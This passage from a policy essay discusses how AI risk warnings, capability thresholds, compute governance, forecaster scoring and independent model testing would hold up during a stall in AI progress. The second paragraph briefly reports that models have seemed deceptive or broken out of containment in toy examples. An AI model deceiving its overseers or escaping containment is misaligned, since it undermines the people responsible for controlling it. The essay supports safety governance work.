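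Anthropic's safety policy, for example, requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches certain capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes several of these thresholds, including the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anyone writing a stall scenario has to decide whether the best models passed such a threshold before progress stopped. The safeguards would apply throughout the stall if they did, and otherwise the threshold would go unused without anyone having been wrong.

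These thresholds are often vague. The same review gave Anthropic 25% for defining them in numbers, and criticized one of the more precise ones for having no method of measurement. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a worse failure, in which the condition is met and nobody acts. A cautious person in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development once a model seemed deceptive or broke out of containment in a toy example. Models have since done such things, and development has continued.

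Company commitments are also easy to drop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* looks back on their purpose and argues that they didn't need to be ironclad, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own published standard. That embarrassment depends on people paying attention, and they may not be several years into a stall.

Governments have mostly based thresholds on computing power instead, because developers can calculate it before training. Capability tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends a computing threshold, with capability tests to help regulators adjust it over time. Legislators could also combine the two by requiring tests for models above a computing threshold and basing the developer's obligations on the results. This would still miss a dangerous small model unless regulators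 could order a test of any model that looked unusually capable.

Officials should be careful with time-based definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best, and acknowledges that a slowdown would leave very few systems within the definition. Defining frontier AI by a fixed level of ability avoids this problem, though somebody has to choose the level.

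### Forecasts and tests that outsiders can check

Grace would like people to score warners on their whole record instead of denouncing them each time a danger fails to appear. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an advocate gives 20 separate dangers a 10% chance each, a sceptic gives each 1%, and two of them happen. The advocate's average score is 0.090 and the sceptic's is 0.098, so the advocate does slightly better even though 18 of the 20 dangers didn't happen.

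Forecasters can't build a track record on extinction, so they have to be scored on smaller events, such as test results or hacking incidents. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* this way, but it was their own work. An outside scorer who fixed the questions and their weights in advance would be more convincing. Still, predicting test results well is only weak evidence that someone is right about catastrophe.

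Independent tests help when a warning is about what a model can already do. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem* says that AI companies announce alarming discoveries while controlling the evidence, so the public gets "a warning, but not a neutral test". It proposes a standing group of public bodies, perhaps starting with the US standards agency NIST and the UK AI Security Institute, that would screen new models within days. An unusually strong claim of danger from the company would be enough to trigger deeper tests, which would take weeks.

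METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best recent example of an outside check, although Anthropic still decided what evidence the public could see. An evaluator can show that a model hacks computers, and others can repeat the test, but many of the gravest warnings are about models that don't exist yet and so can't be tested.

### Rewriting a dated warning

In its July 2026 article on ControlAI's campaign, Fortune told readers that artificial general intelligence "could be as little as three years away". The "could" makes this hard to prove wrong, but in the example stall, critics would certainly quote it in July 2029. A conditional version might read:

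> If independent tests show that an AI system can do a company's AI research without human researchers, the company should not use it to build a more powerful one until outside evaluators have examined it. Nobody knows whether this will happen within three years or take decades, so the law has to be ready beforehand.

A five-year stall would leave this warning untested. It also gives a politician something to do, which the original doesn't.

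The new version is less urgent, however. The original's three years, counted from July 2026, end just before the last possible date for Britain's next general election, so an MP who believed it would see the danger as this Parliament's problem. An MP who reads the new version can reasonably suggest waiting for the test results. The new version's last sentence is meant to prevent that, and advocates can support it by pointing out that California took 15 months to get from a vetoed bill to a law in force.

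Advocates could recover more of the urgency by adding a probability, such as a 20% chance by July 2029. By the earlier arithmetic, they would lose little trust with a careful listener if nothing happened, though less careful listeners might remember only the year. They should also say when they would reconsider, because a warning that is never reassessed looks like an excuse. For instance, they could promise to lower their estimate publicly if no system has come close to passing the test by 2036.
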